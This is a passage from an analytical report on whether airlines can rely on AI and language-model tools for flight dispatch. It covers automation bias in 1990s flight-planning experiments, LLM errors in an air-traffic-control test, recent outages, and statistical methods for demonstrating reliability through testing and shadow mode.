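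Road and transit operators, who face similar problems, offer little evidence that language models can do this work reliably. *Large Language Models in Transportation Systems Management and Operations* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) surveys research up to August 2026 and identifies 127 reports of such uses. Ninety-seven were offline tests or simulations, one was a limited live pilot, and none documented sustained routine operation. The survey searched only one index, using English terms, and companies may use systems they never write about. Still, an airline that buys a disruption agent now will be among the first to learn how one performs in live operations.

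### Sounding right

Another problem is that an agent can give a fluent explanation for a bad plan. The most direct evidence available from aviation is *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models*, an August 2026 test in which nine models scored well on callsigns and brevity but poorly on correctness.

The researchers transcribed a sightseeing flight by a small Cessna around San Francisco Bay and kept the pilot's 36 transmissions fixed. Each model played the controller and answered them in turn, over 540 conversations in all. Another model, GPT-5.5, graded a sample of the replies against what the real controller had said. It graded only the replies closest to the controller's words, so the average for correctness was low even for replies near the models' best. A human expert regraded 180 replies more generously, giving them 3.79 out of 5 for correctness compared with GPT-5.5's 2.89, but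 both scored correctness lower than any other criterion. The expert could see GPT-5.5's grades, which probably brought the two sets of grades closer together.

Early errors also led to later ones. Under the longest and strictest set of instructions, models tended to fall back on answering "Roger". At one point the controller had to end radar service and pass the Cessna to Hayward's frequency, and a model that had already answered "Roger" did so again. When the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with the real controller's, the model got the handover right. But the real replies included winds and pressure settings, and models that had read them were more likely to add invented figures unprompted.

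The researchers warn that people use fluency as a cue for how closely to check, so dispatchers might give a well-written justification for a diversion or an aircraft swap less scrutiny than it needs. An assistant that works from its own earlier messages through a ten-hour shift could also repeat a morning mistake in the afternoon. Airlines can reduce that risk by having the program reread the current fuel, weather and release from the airline's database before each answer, and by having it copy figures rather than generate them.

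The scores themselves do not carry over to dispatch. The models had no radar picture, traffic information or live weather, while a dispatch tool could have all the data on the dispatcher's screen. Controllers answer by voice within seconds, whereas a dispatcher usually has minutes to read a draft before sending it. The captain can also question a strange message, unlike the fixed pilot in the test. The test covered only one flight in one area, and companies have since released stronger models. A fair test for dispatch would use recorded airline flights with their live data and score whether the model chose the right action separately from how well it phrased the message.

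### When the tools or the data fail

Outages can affect dispatchers in very different ways, as two failures within four days in November 2026 showed. At about 15:30 Eastern time on Friday, November 13, the FAA stopped departures nationwide. FAA's *Nationwide Ground Stop* describes the cause as a technical problem. Flights resumed at 20:15. According to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA investigates network failure that grounded flights nationwide*, the network had become unstable at 17 of the 22 centres that control en route traffic while nearly 3,500 aircraft were in the air. Some radio and radar feeds kept working throughout.

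The FAA's administrator, Bryan Bedford, later told Congress that, according to preliminary findings, a contractor's technician in Arkansas had forced through the installation of a router on a faulty fibre line, which set off a flood of signals across the network (FedScoop, *Improper configuration, installation led to FAA nationwide ground stop, administrator says*). The contractor, L3Harris, blamed an incompatibility between two types of router. Neither explanation involves SMART, the FAA's new AI tool for predicting congestion, which some people had suspected. Its maker denied any link, according to Rose, Kim and Chappell (2026), in *FAA issues nationwide ground stop for all U.S. airports*.

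The airlines' own systems did not cause the ground stop, and dispatchers could reach crews without relying on controllers. Chokshi's *Pilots and controllers kept communicating during ground stop of US flights* lists text messages from dispatchers and satellite links among aviation's backups. The FAA requires an independent communication system for this purpose.

The halt still undid much of the afternoon's planning. A two-and-a-half-hour flight due to leave at 15:45 would have needed a destination forecast for 17:15 to 19:15. If it left at 20:30 instead, the forecast had to cover 22:00 to midnight, and the dispatcher might have to add an alternate and fuel. A dispatcher who had signed in at 11:00 would reach the ordinary ten-hour duty limit at 21:00, less than an hour after departures restarted. Software that rechecks every waiting release against its new departure time would help most at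 such times, because it can test hundreds of flights at once.

Faster planning alone would not have repaired the schedule. Lin (2026), in *Walkie-talkie and paper just doesn’t cut it anymore*, reports nearly 18,000 cancellations after a stop of less than five hours, and attributes part of the slow recovery to ground crews' reliance on radios and paper. A recovery program without data on which aircraft have been loaded, or where a crew is, will produce plans that the airport cannot carry out.

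On Monday, November 16, United Airlines had a failure of its own. According to a pilots' union memo described in The Straits Times' *United Airlines says technology outage that delayed departures has been resolved*, the airline could not supply the final aircraft weights that pilots need for takeoff calculations, and several applications that pilots use were down. By early evening United had delayed 645 flights, a fifth of its schedule, and cancelled 25. Flights already in the air were unaffected. The airline said the disruption lasted about an hour, while ABC News' *1.5-hour-long system outage forces United Airlines to delay departing flights* (2026) reports more than 90 minutes.

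Dispatch systems have failed in the same way. In December 2024 a network hardware fault at American Airlines took down flight planning, dispatch and weight calculations for about an hour, according to *American Airlines Halted Nationwide By IT Outage*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing about a later outage at the airline.

In these cases the airline could keep aircraft at the gate, which is expensive but safe. It can't do that if its flight-following software fails while hundreds of aircraft are in the air. Suppose good alerts let a dispatcher watch 40 active flights instead of 20, and checking one by hand takes two minutes. If the alerts fail, checking all 40 flights takes 80 minutes, compared with 40 minutes for 20 flights. An aircraft with 20 minutes of spare fuel could run short between checks.

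An intermittent fault like the FAA's is harder to notice than a complete one, because some aircraft keep updating while others stand still on the screen. The software should therefore alert the dispatcher when an aircraft misses reports, for example two in a row. The airline also needs a recent copy of each flight's fuel, alternate and last position on a separate system, sorted by spare fuel, so the dispatcher can start with the aircraft that have the least time.

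## How dispatchers respond to wrong advice

When a dispatch tool crashes, the dispatcher knows to take over, but if it keeps running and gives bad advice, the dispatcher has to notice the mistake first. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) defines automation bias as over-relying on an automated system, even when other information contradicts it. This bias could lead a dispatcher to accept a route too close to a storm, or to miss a runway closure that the tool ranked too low.

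The most direct evidence for flight planning comes from NASA-funded experiments in the early 1990s. Researchers led from Ohio State University built a planning tool and recorded how people used it, including in one case where it suggested a bad route. The software is obsolete, but like most commercial planning systems today, it treated a single weather forecast as certain.

### Three versions of one tool

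Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, tested 30 pilots from eight major airlines who had flown an average of 9,300 hours as commercial pilots. Each session took three hours, about half of it training.

The tool showed a map of the United States with current weather and a one-hour forecast. It could compare the flight time, fuel and distance of up to four routes. The researchers randomly assigned ten pilots to each of three versions:

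- In the sketching version, the pilot drew a route by clicking on one waypoint after another, and the computer worked out the altitudes, fuel and arrival time.
- In the on-request version, the pilot could also set limits on turbulence and precipitation and ask the computer for the shortest route within them.
- The automatic version had the same features, but the computer also suggested a route as soon as it detected a problem with the original one. Its limits were no turbulence and no precipitation.

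All the pilots solved the same four cases in the same order, thinking aloud. In each case the aircraft had taken off less than 20 minutes earlier and had bad weather ahead. The table shows how many of the ten pilots in each group made a particular choice.

| Case | Choice | Sketching | On request | Automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Portland to Northbrook, Illinois | The computer's route, close to the storm | 2 | 9 | 9 |
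| 2. Oakland to Joliet, Illinois | Not going north, the faster way round | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Cheyenne to San Antonio | The computer's route between two severe storms | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4. Albuquerque to New Orleans | The shorter route, on the side the storm was moving towards | 5 | 5 | 7 |

In Case 1 every pilot went north of the storm, but six of the ten sketchers kept farther away from it than the computer's route did. The recordings show that this was because sketchers had to zoom in to draw the next leg from the point where the route could either turn towards the destination or continue clear of the storm. There they saw how close the shorter leg came to the storm and asked what would happen if the forecast was wrong. Most of the other pilots looked at a finished route on the national map and decided it was fine. The researchers considered all of these routes reasonable, but had not predicted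 the difference.

Case 2 showed the weakness of sketching. Four sketchers went south, where the storm looked smaller, and into a headwind, which added about eight minutes and 3% to fuel use. Three of the sketchers had not looked at the wind map. The computer accounted for the wind, and nobody in the automatic group made this mistake. An airline that compared the three versions on days like this would choose the automatic one.

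The design had no clear effect in Case 4. The northern route saved three minutes and 368 pounds of fuel, and pilots disagreed about whether those savings justified flying on the side the storm was moving towards.

### The route between two storms

In Case 3, thunderstorms were scattered between Cheyenne and San Antonio, some reaching 43,000 feet, 10,000 feet above the aircraft's maximum altitude. With its limits set to no turbulence and no precipitation, the computer suggested the more dangerous route, which ran east between two severe storms. The forecast showed the gap staying open, but summer storms in Texas are volatile, and these two could have merged. When pilots allowed light turbulence and precipitation, the computer suggested a western route, which the researchers considered much better.

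One of the ten sketchers, three of the on-request group and four of the automatic group chose the eastern route. Smith, McCoy and colleagues, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning*, summarise this as one design causing four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. That ratio is uncertain because each group had only ten people. If the design made no difference, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about 30% of the time.

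The middle figure is also uncertain. In their December 1991 progress report, *Enroute Flight Planning*, Smith and McCoy reported that none of the first nine on-request pilots chose the eastern route. One more pilot could not have raised that count to three, so the researchers probably reclassified some of the choices.

The recordings are stronger evidence than the counts because they show how the suggestion misled people. Nine of the ten in the automatic group did not simply accept it but worked out routes on more than one side of the weather, compared with five sketchers and three pilots in the on-request group. Several then made the same mistake. They worked out a western route and rejected it only because moderate turbulence was forecast for its last third. With no other alternative in mind, they went back to the computer's route without asking how reliable the forecast for that route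 was. At least one of them said afterwards that the western route was better. According to Smith and McCoy, all four pilots in the automatic group who chose the eastern route judged it a very poor choice in the debriefing.

This matters for airlines that want to use software logs to see whether dispatchers check the AI's advice. The automatic group would look the most careful in these logs, since nearly all of them drew up alternatives. A log can record that a dispatcher opened a second route, but not whether they compared the two routes on the risk that mattered.

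Sketching did not prevent every error. The sketcher who took the eastern route chose each waypoint because it looked farthest from a storm, and never compared the whole eastern route with the western one. Another sketcher flew all the way around the eastern side of the weather, using 24% more fuel than the western route needed. Some pilots planned the first part of the flight from the forecast map when they should have used current weather, apparently without noticing which one was on the screen.

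The researchers found no apparent link between a pilot's performance and hours of experience, but with only 30 pilots they could easily have missed a modest link. Still, an airline should not assume that experience protects its senior staff from being misled by wrong advice.

### The same cases with dispatchers

Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993), in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*, repeated the experiment with 27 airline dispatchers. Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997) later analysed both groups in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, where "brittleness" means the way software can fail in situations its designers did not foresee. They concluded that a computer's suggestion can change how people assess a situation and compare their options if it appears early in their own thinking, and that a poor suggestion can strongly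 push them towards a poor decision.

Dispatchers may make this mistake more or less often than the pilots' one, three and four in ten. They plan routes every day and may know better how forecasts go wrong. But they also have less time. The experiment left about 90 minutes for four cases and a debriefing, or up to 22 minutes a case, while a dispatcher with 38 flights in a ten-hour shift has less than 16 minutes for each, including following it to its destination. The pilots may also have been less careful than they would be at work, because no aircraft was at risk.

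The experiment also predates language models, which can write a justification for each proposal. In Case 3, a model could have truthfully written that the eastern route avoided all forecast turbulence and precipitation, which would have drawn attention to the criterion that misled the pilots. It could also have written that the route depended on a gap between two storms staying open, which might have helped. An airline would have to test its own tool's explanations, including on cases where the tool is wrong.

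### Suggesting a plan or criticising one

Airlines commonly respond to concerns about bad advice by keeping a person "in the loop", with the final say over the plan. Smith and McCoy thought this too vague to guide a design, because designers and users both make mistakes. Designers may overlook a type of situation, misjudge how the program will respond to it, or leave out something too hard to model. Users may, for example, fail to check the wind. The right design depends on which errors are likely and how much harm they would do.

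A critiquing tool looks for problems in a plan after the dispatcher has made it. For example, a dispatcher plans the San Diego to Dallas flight with 19,500 pounds of fuel and no alternate. The tool compares the plan with the latest forecast and warns that the ceiling at Dallas will fall to 1,800 feet within an hour of arrival. The dispatcher adds Austin as an alternate and 4,000 pounds of fuel. The dispatcher has looked at the weather and formed an opinion before the warning appears, so the warning adds to their judgement instead of replacing it.

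The best direct evidence for critiquing comes from blood banks, where medical technologists identify the antibodies in a patient's blood from a series of test results before a transfusion. It is easy to rule out an antibody by mistake. *The antibody identification assistant (AIDA)* (Guerlain, Smith and colleagues, 1995) compared technologists using software that criticised their reasoning with technologists who had no support. The group with the software made fewer misdiagnoses over four cases, and chance alone would produce such a difference less than once in 200,000 times. The study did not test software that gives its own answer first, so it does not show which design is safer.

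*Weasel*, a paper by Hayes, Larson and Ravinder on software for military planners, summarises the 1997 flight-planning analysis as finding that bad suggestions seemed to do less harm when people explored the problem before seeing the computer's answer. This indirect evidence supports having the person plan first, whether the software then criticises the plan or offers an alternative.

A critiquing tool can still be wrong. In Case 3, a tool with the same forecast and limits would have warned of turbulence on the good western route and flagged no problems on the dangerous eastern one. A dispatcher who had sketched the western route might then have switched to the eastern one. Dispatchers may also take the absence of a warning as approval. Having dispatchers sketch a route before the tool critiques it protects their judgement, but it doesn't make up for knowledge the software lacks.

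Critiquing also saves less time, because the dispatcher still has to plan each flight. If drafting a plan takes five minutes, 38 flights take more than three hours of a ten-hour shift. With critiquing, dispatchers may also miss good options. According to Aerospace America, people tend to stick with familiar routes, while Flyways often suggests ones that dispatchers might not have considered. In the experiment, the computer's suggestions prevented the headwind mistake in Case 2.

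An airline could get some of both benefits if the dispatcher chose a rough direction, such as "west of the storms", before the software showed its route. That takes seconds and leaves the detailed search to the computer. If the software disagrees, the dispatcher has two options to compare. Layton and colleagues proposed a similar remedy, in which the computer shows the best route on each side of a storm. They also suggested warning the user about any route that passes too close to a developing storm, or withholding it. They offered these remedies only as proposals, and cautioned that people might fixate on the routes shown and overlook a better one.

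Flyways prompts dispatchers for a reason after each rejection, which makes refusing a route slightly more work than accepting it. An airline could also ask dispatchers what would make a route unsafe, for a sample of the routes they accept. A dispatcher who answers "if the gap closes" has thought about the forecast and can watch for that after takeoff.

Extra steps may not lead to better decisions. *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming* (2017) describes a simulation of dispatchers' flight following with an automated route planner. Features meant to help people work with the planner reduced participants' workload, but participants took longer to send changes to the aircraft. They may have been checking more carefully, or the procedure may just have been slower. The study's two measures, workload and eye movements, do not show whether the changes were any safer.

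### Losing the skill to check

The pilots in the 1994 experiment had used the tool for only about 90 minutes before the test, too short a time for it to weaken their skills. Years of accepting good suggestions might weaken a dispatcher's skills, because a dispatcher who rarely works out routes round storms gets less practice at judging them.

*The Future of Air Traffic Control* (National Academies, 1998) concluded that the continued use of automation for most functions eventually risks degrading the manual skills of the people who used to perform them. They would then react more slowly in emergencies that required those skills. The study recommended recurrent training because the automation, or something it depends on, will fail at some point.

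How dispatchers respond may also depend on the kind of work the software takes over. Aviation Today's *How Increasing Levels of Automation Impact Air Traffic Controllers* (2022) quotes a researcher, Rieth, who said that people are more likely to feel a loss of autonomy and competence when automation moves from supplying information to making decisions. In dispatch, that would be the change from a tool that displays forecast winds to one that picks the route. Feeling less competent could make a dispatcher slower to overrule the software, even if their skills haven't declined.

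Rieth and colleagues favour adaptable automation, which lets users change how much the software does. Their findings suggested that it can be used without harming controllers' performance or increasing their workload. A dispatcher could plan some flights alone and ask for suggestions on others. But if dispatchers alone decide how much to use it, they may rely on the software most on stormy days, when they are short of time and bad advice is most dangerous.

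A related idea is the lumberjack effect, named for the way taller trees fall harder. As Textor (2020) describes it in a psychology thesis, the more of a task automation takes over, the more it helps when it works and the worse people perform when it fails. Researchers disagree about how well this laboratory finding applies to trained professionals in realistic conditions. Dispatchers might do better than laboratory volunteers, but an airline can find out only by testing its own dispatchers.

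Mohrmann (2026) argues in *Solving the Brittleness Problem* that modern flight crews have become increasingly distant from the workings of their complex aircraft, and that this limits further progress in safety. Over roughly the same period, accidents per million flights fell by 60% while the number of flights more than tripled. Automation, along with better engines, training and air traffic control, could have made flying safer overall even if it weakened some of the crews' skills. An airline that watches only its accident record would not notice the lost skills until the automation failed.

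Practice has to match the skill at risk. A dispatcher who plans one flight per shift unaided gets 200 practice flights in a 200-shift year, but most will be on calm days. Dispatchers would learn more by planning flights from recorded storm days before seeing the software's suggestion and what the weather did. Some exercises should use suggestions that turned out to be bad.

### The combined error rate

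An airline that relies on a dispatcher to catch a tool's mistakes needs to know how many get past both:

*errors that get through = tool's error rate × dispatcher's miss rate when the tool is wrong.*

Suppose the tool makes a serious error in 1 of every 1,000 releases. If the dispatcher misses one in ten of these errors, 1 release in 10,000 goes out with the error. If the dispatcher misses half, the figure is 1 in 2,000. At 1,500 flights a day, that is about one bad release a week in the first case and five in the second.

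Multiplying the two rates is valid only if the second measures how often dispatchers miss the tool's own errors while seeing its advice. A miss rate from ordinary work without the tool is probably too low, for four reasons.

Difficult conditions can mislead the software and the person at the same time. In this invented example, a tool and its dispatchers handle 100,000 releases:

| Weather | Releases | Tool's errors | Dispatchers' miss rate | Errors that get through |
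|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99,000 | 20 | 2% | 0.4 |
| Difficult | 1,000 | 80 | 60% | 48 |

The tool's error rate is still 1 in 1,000. If the airline measured its dispatchers by planting errors in randomly chosen releases, nearly all the planted errors would fall on ordinary days, and the dispatchers would miss only about 2.6% of them. The airline would then expect dispatchers to miss two or three of the tool's errors, but they would actually miss 48. The formula should use a miss rate of 48%, because most of the tool's errors happen when dispatchers are most likely to miss them.

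The tool and the dispatcher may also rely on the same wrong forecast. In that case, even a careful dispatcher will approve the route unless they check another source, such as current radar or pilots' reports.

Third, the advice itself changes the dispatcher's judgement. In Case 3 of the experiment, people who made their own plans chose the bad route one time in ten, while those who saw it suggested first chose it four times in ten. If that difference is real, an airline that used the one-in-ten figure for a tool that makes suggestions first would underestimate the errors getting through by a factor of four.

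A more reliable tool gives dispatchers less practice at finding its errors. A dispatcher who handles 38 flights a shift for 200 shifts a year would see seven or eight errors a year if the tool erred on 1 flight in 1,000, and less than one if it erred on 1 in 10,000. If dispatchers came to trust the better tool and missed half of its errors instead of a tenth, the rate of errors getting through would only halve, from 1 in 10,000 flights to 1 in 20,000. If they still missed a tenth, it would fall to 1 in 100,000.

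The captain provides another check but is exposed to some of the same problems. A captain who receives a finished release sees the proposed route before forming an opinion, as the pilots in the automatic group did, and probably reads the same forecast, so an airline cannot simply multiply by a third rate taken from captains' work on other flights. The captain has some separate evidence, such as the aircraft's radar and the view from the cockpit, but much of it arrives only after takeoff, when the fuel load is fixed.

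## How much reliability, and how to show it

To estimate how many bad releases get past both a tool and its dispatcher, an airline needs the tool's error rate and the dispatcher's miss rate when the tool is wrong. It can't measure either rate until it decides which mistakes to count.

### What counts as a failure

A badly formatted message and a release without its required alternate are both errors, and a single error rate that covers both is nearly useless. Sorting errors by what happened to the flight gives four classes:

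- A slip affects only the form, such as an odd abbreviation in a message.
- A caught error is wrong content that the dispatcher, the captain or a checking program corrects in time.
- An escaped error is wrong content that nobody corrects, on a flight that still has its legal fuel, a usable runway and any alternate it needs.
- An unsafe release also goes uncorrected, and leaves the flight without one of those things.

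The airline also has to score the tool's unchecked work. A serious error here is one that would endanger the flight if nobody caught it.

| Task | A slip | A serious error | Count errors per |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting data | A duplicated weather report | An old forecast shown as current | Flight |
| Checking legal limits | A warning in the wrong colour | A missing alternate passed as legal | Flight |
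| Ranking notices | Two trivial notices in the wrong order | The closure of the landing runway near the bottom | Critical notice |
| Flagging flights | The same alert twice | No alert for a flight running short of fuel | Flight with a real problem |
| Drafting routes and fuel | A route one minute longer than the best | A route between two storms without the fuel to go round them | Flight |
| Routine messages | A missing abbreviation | A wrong altitude, or a message to the wrong aircraft | Message |
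| Advising on diversions | Airports in an awkward order | An airport that the aircraft cannot reach | Diversion |

The last column can greatly change the result. A screening tool that misses 15 of an airline's 3,000 critical notices a day has a miss rate of 1 in 200. If the 15 misses are divided by all 150,000 notices instead, the rate is 1 in 10,000.

Forecasts need a different measure. If a tool gives Dallas a 10% chance of closing and Dallas closes, the tool was not necessarily wrong. The airline has to check that, across all the occasions when the tool predicted 10%, the airport closed about a tenth of the time. It should also write down its definitions before the test starts, because a supplier or manager who has just seen a serious error has a motive to reclassify it as a slip.

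### Aviation's severity scale

The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance for designing equipment installed in large aircraft, has a scale that links the harm a failure does to how often it is allowed to happen. The last column below applies that scale to an airline with 1,500 flights a day of two and a half hours each, or 3,750 flight hours a day.

| Class | Effect | Highest average probability per flight hour | At 3,750 hours a day |
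|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly less safety margin or slightly more work for the crew, such as a routine change of flight plan | About 1 in 1,000 | Four a day |
| Major | Significantly less margin, possibly injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | One every 27 days |
| Hazardous | Much less margin, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million | One every 7 years |
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | About 1 in a billion | One every 730 years |

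Each limit applies to one kind of failure, not to all failures together. The International Federation of Airworthiness explains that European rules for large aircraft also require more severe failures to be less probable. The European definitions quoted by Sassofia (2024), a training company, closely match the American ones.

The scale fits dispatch only loosely. It covers equipment on the aircraft, while dispatch software runs in an office. It also counts failures per flight hour. That suits an engine, which can fail at any moment, better than a release, which is a single decision. Similarly, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) note in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* that a rate per flight may be more sensible for flight controls, because their failures are most dangerous at takeoff and landing.

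The harm from a dispatch error also depends on events outside the software. Suppose a tool omits a required alternate airport on 1 flight in 100,000, the destination closes for 1 in 100 of those flights, and 1 in 10 of the diverted crews cannot reach another airport. These invented figures multiply to 1 flight in 100 million, or about four per billion flight hours, which is four times the catastrophic limit. The true figure would probably be worse, because the same storms would confuse the tool and close the airport.

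The FAA's guidance on single failures carries over well to dispatch. The agency does not allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, and it generally does not accept that a single failure is too improbable to matter. This supports an independent check on every output that could leave an aircraft without fuel or a runway, however good the tool's record is.

### How often dispatchers make mistakes

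The severity scale sets absolute limits, but an airline deciding whether to rely on a tool also wants to know whether the tool does better than its dispatchers. No published study appears to give dispatchers' error rate per flight.

The nearest is an audit at Iran Air, described in *Adaptation of Line Operations Safety Audit (LOSA) to Dispatch Operations (DOSA)* (Khoshkhoo, 2017). Trained observers watched 36 dispatch shifts of 10 to 12 hours and recorded 152 errors, or 4.2 a shift on average. One shift had 16 errors and four had none. The dispatchers mismanaged 47% of the errors, and 22% of the errors led to another error or to an unsafe condition. Twelve of the errors, spread over eight shifts, involved inadequate analysis of NOTAMs.

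The audit does not give the number of flights. If each shift had covered 38, as in the American sample day, the observers would have seen a NOTAM error on about 1 flight in 114. This is a rough guess about one airline in 2015, where each dispatcher may have handled far fewer flights. The audit also counted lapses such as a missing shift briefing, many of which would not be serious errors under the definition above. But people who know they are being watched may work more carefully than usual.

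Incident reports give a very different picture. Connell and Doyle (2013), who worked on the reporting system that NASA runs for the FAA, counted 1,065 reports from dispatchers in 2012. More than half were about published material or company policy, 154 about federal regulations, and 23 about fuel. They give US airline, cargo and military traffic as 62,000 flights a day, so dispatchers filed about one report for every 21,000 flights.

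Nobody knows what share of their errors dispatchers report, because reporting is voluntary and people can report only the mistakes they notice. They have an incentive to report, since the FAA waives penalties for most inadvertent violations reported within ten days, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Dispatcher reports jumped to 1,065 after never exceeding 730 in any earlier year since NASA's system began counting them separately in 2007, and the jump is better evidence of a change in reporting than of a change in errors. A researcher writing in the safety magazine *HindSight* (2023) found no earlier studies of dispatchers' attitudes to voluntary reporting.

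Errors can also be hard to assign to one person. *Performance Data Errors in Air Carrier Operations* looked at wrong weights and takeoff figures, which several groups of employees help produce, and found that the problem went well beyond pilots' typing mistakes.

The reports are more useful as a source of test cases. In one, a captain asked for a takeoff alternate, an airport to use if the flight has to land soon after departure and cannot return. The dispatcher, busy with other flights, scanned the options quickly and amended the release, and noticed only after takeoff that the weather at the chosen airport was below the legal minimum. A program that checks legal limits should catch this mistake, and an airline can include the case in the test.

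An airline that wants a baseline will have to measure its own dispatchers on the same flights and with the same definitions it uses to evaluate the tool.

### The rule of three

Suppose a tool makes a serious error on any flight with probability *p*, and that errors on different flights are unrelated. The chance that it gets through *n* flights without one is *(1 − p)ⁿ*. A clean record cannot prove that *p* is zero, but it makes large values of *p* implausible. The usual cut-off is the value that would produce a clean record only 5% of the time:

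*(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05*

Taking logarithms gives *n × ln(1 − p) = −3.0*. For small *p*, *ln(1 − p)* is almost exactly *−p*, so

*p ≈ 3 ÷ n.*

Under the rule of three, the airline can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3 in *n* after *n* flights without a failure. To show a rate below 1 in 100,000, it needs 300,000 flights without a failure, which takes 200 days at 1,500 flights a day. If the tool fails once during the test, the 3 becomes 4.74, and if it fails twice, the 3 becomes 6.30.

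| Rate to show | No failures | One failure | Two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 20 days | 32 days | 42 days |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 200 days | 316 days | 420 days |
| Below 1 in a million | 5.5 years | 8.7 years | 11.5 years |
| Below 1 in 10 million | 55 years | 87 years | 115 years |

The airline has to choose the length of the test in advance. Suppose it plans for 300,000 flights, sees one failure, and only then extends the test to 474,000. A tool that fails on average once in 100,000 flights now has a second chance to pass, which raises its probability of passing from 5% to about 7.6%. Each further extension raises it again.

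A tool also has to be much better than the target to be likely to pass. One with a true rate of 1 in 300,000, three times better than required, has only a 37% chance of a clean run over 300,000 flights. For a 95% chance it would need a rate of about 1 in 6 million.

The rule assumes that errors are unrelated, but errors on flights in the same storm are related. If 1% of flights meet difficult weather, a test of 300,000 flights includes 3,000 of them. Even if the tool handles all 3,000 correctly, the rule shows only that its error rate in such weather is below 1 in 1,000. Showing an error rate below 1 in 100,000 in difficult weather alone would take 55 years.

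Even the 1 in 1,000 bound is too low. If those 3,000 flights came from 30 storms, and one bad prediction could spoil the plans of every flight in a storm, the airline has closer to 30 trials than 3,000, and the bound is nearer to 10%. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) handles this problem by adding a second unknown to the calculation, the probability that the software fails on its next run given that it failed on the last one. A simpler option is for the airline to report the number of separate storms alongside the number of flights.

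### Where testing runs out

Butler and Finelli, of NASA, applied this kind of arithmetic to flight-control computers in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before it failed. That is more than a million years for one copy, or 114 years for 10,000 copies running side by side. They concluded that testing could not establish failure rates that low.

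Littlewood and Strigini reached the same conclusion by a different argument. An observer who knows nothing about the software and sees it run for some time without failing should give it only an even chance of running that long again without failing. After 300,000 flights without a failure, that observer should see an even chance of a failure in the next 300,000. A claim of far greater reliability has to rest on something known before the test, and they argued that a record of good engineering practice rarely justifies so strong a belief.

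Fixing each failure as it appears doesn't make the method work, because frequent faults show up early and the remaining rare ones take longer and longer to find. After 40 failures, one command-and-control system had needed testing for 22 times as long as the average time between failures it had reached. After 130 failures, the ratio was 70. A fix may also introduce a new fault that is worse than the old one.

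Multiplying two tools' error rates doesn't show how reliable they are together either, because it assumes their errors are unrelated. Both papers reject that assumption, since programs written separately tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. Two forecasting models trained on the same weather records probably would too.

Dispatch is an easier case than flight control because people and programs can check a release before it takes effect, so the tool does not need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. A dispatch tool also works more slowly, handling one flight at a time instead of ten inputs a second. Butler and Finelli allow an exception for slow systems that a computer can test much faster than real time. At one second per flight, a computer could replay 3 million recorded flights in 35 days instead of 5.5 years. They add that someone has to decide whether each answer was right,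 which may take far longer than producing it.

In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini agreed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible. They thought the main doubt was now about the test itself, especially the "oracle", the program or person that grades the answers. If a grader overlooks half of the tool's serious errors, a clean run of *n* flights supports a bound of only 6 ÷ *n* on the rate of serious errors. They also rejected the idea, which others had attributed to them, that there is a fixed numerical limit to the reliability anyone can show. The limit depends on the system and on the evidence available about it.

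For dispatch tasks, how much reliability a test can demonstrate depends mostly on who or what grades the output. A second program can grade a fuel total almost instantly, but a person grading 3 million route suggestions at five minutes each would need 250,000 hours.

### Shadow mode

An airline can begin by running a tool in shadow mode, where it receives the same live data as the dispatchers but they don't see its plans, rankings or alerts. The software stores each output with the time and the data behind it, and the airline later compares the tool's answers with what the dispatchers did. Bad advice can't hurt anyone during the trial, and the comparison measures the dispatchers' error rate as well as the tool's.

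A disagreement between the tool and a dispatcher does not show which was wrong, since two routes around a storm can both be good. *Air Traffic Control Using Large Language Models* used graders as well as measures of similar wording because a controller can answer a pilot correctly in several ways. Experienced dispatchers should therefore review each disagreement without knowing which answer came from the tool. If the tool and the dispatchers disagree on 5% of 1,500 daily flights, and two reviewers spend ten minutes each on every case, the reviews take 25 hours of work a day.

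The tool and the dispatcher can also both be wrong when they agree, for example if they used the same bad forecast, so reviewers need to check a sample of those flights too. A 1% sample would cover about 1,400 flights after 100 days. Finding no errors in it would show only that shared errors affect fewer than about 1 in 470 of the flights on which the two agree.

Shadow mode can't show how dispatchers react to the tool, since they never see its advice. It gives the tool's error rate but not how often dispatchers would miss those errors.

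### Comparing the tool with dispatchers

Because shadow mode gives two answers for every flight, the airline can compare them in pairs. Suppose reviewers judge 10,000 flights, about a week's flying, and find this:

| | Tool right | Tool wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dispatcher right | 9,950 | 12 |
| Dispatcher wrong | 28 | 10 |

The tool made 22 serious errors and the dispatchers made 38. Only the 40 flights on which one was right and the other wrong count towards deciding which is better. The tool was wrong on 12 of these and the dispatchers on 28. If they were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about 1 time in 60. One week can therefore give fairly strong evidence that the tool makes fewer errors than dispatchers, although showing an error rate below 1 in 100,000 takes 200 days. The paired comparison gives results quickly because the tool and the dispatchers face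 the same weather, airports and traffic.

It is just as important that dispatchers working alone made a serious error on 10 of the 22 flights where the tool did. If the errors were unrelated, we would expect both to be wrong on fewer than one flight in the 10,000. The dispatchers would therefore have been a poor safeguard on those 22 flights even before the tool's advice influenced them.

The airline still has to test dispatchers while they use the tool. In a simulator, one group could plan recorded flights with the tool and another could plan the same flights without it. The tool's advice would include real errors collected in shadow mode, which occur mostly in difficult weather. If dispatchers overlooked 12 of 200 such errors, the observed miss rate would be 6%, and the airline could be 95% confident that the true rate in those conditions was below 10%.

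### Past storms and deliberately rare cases

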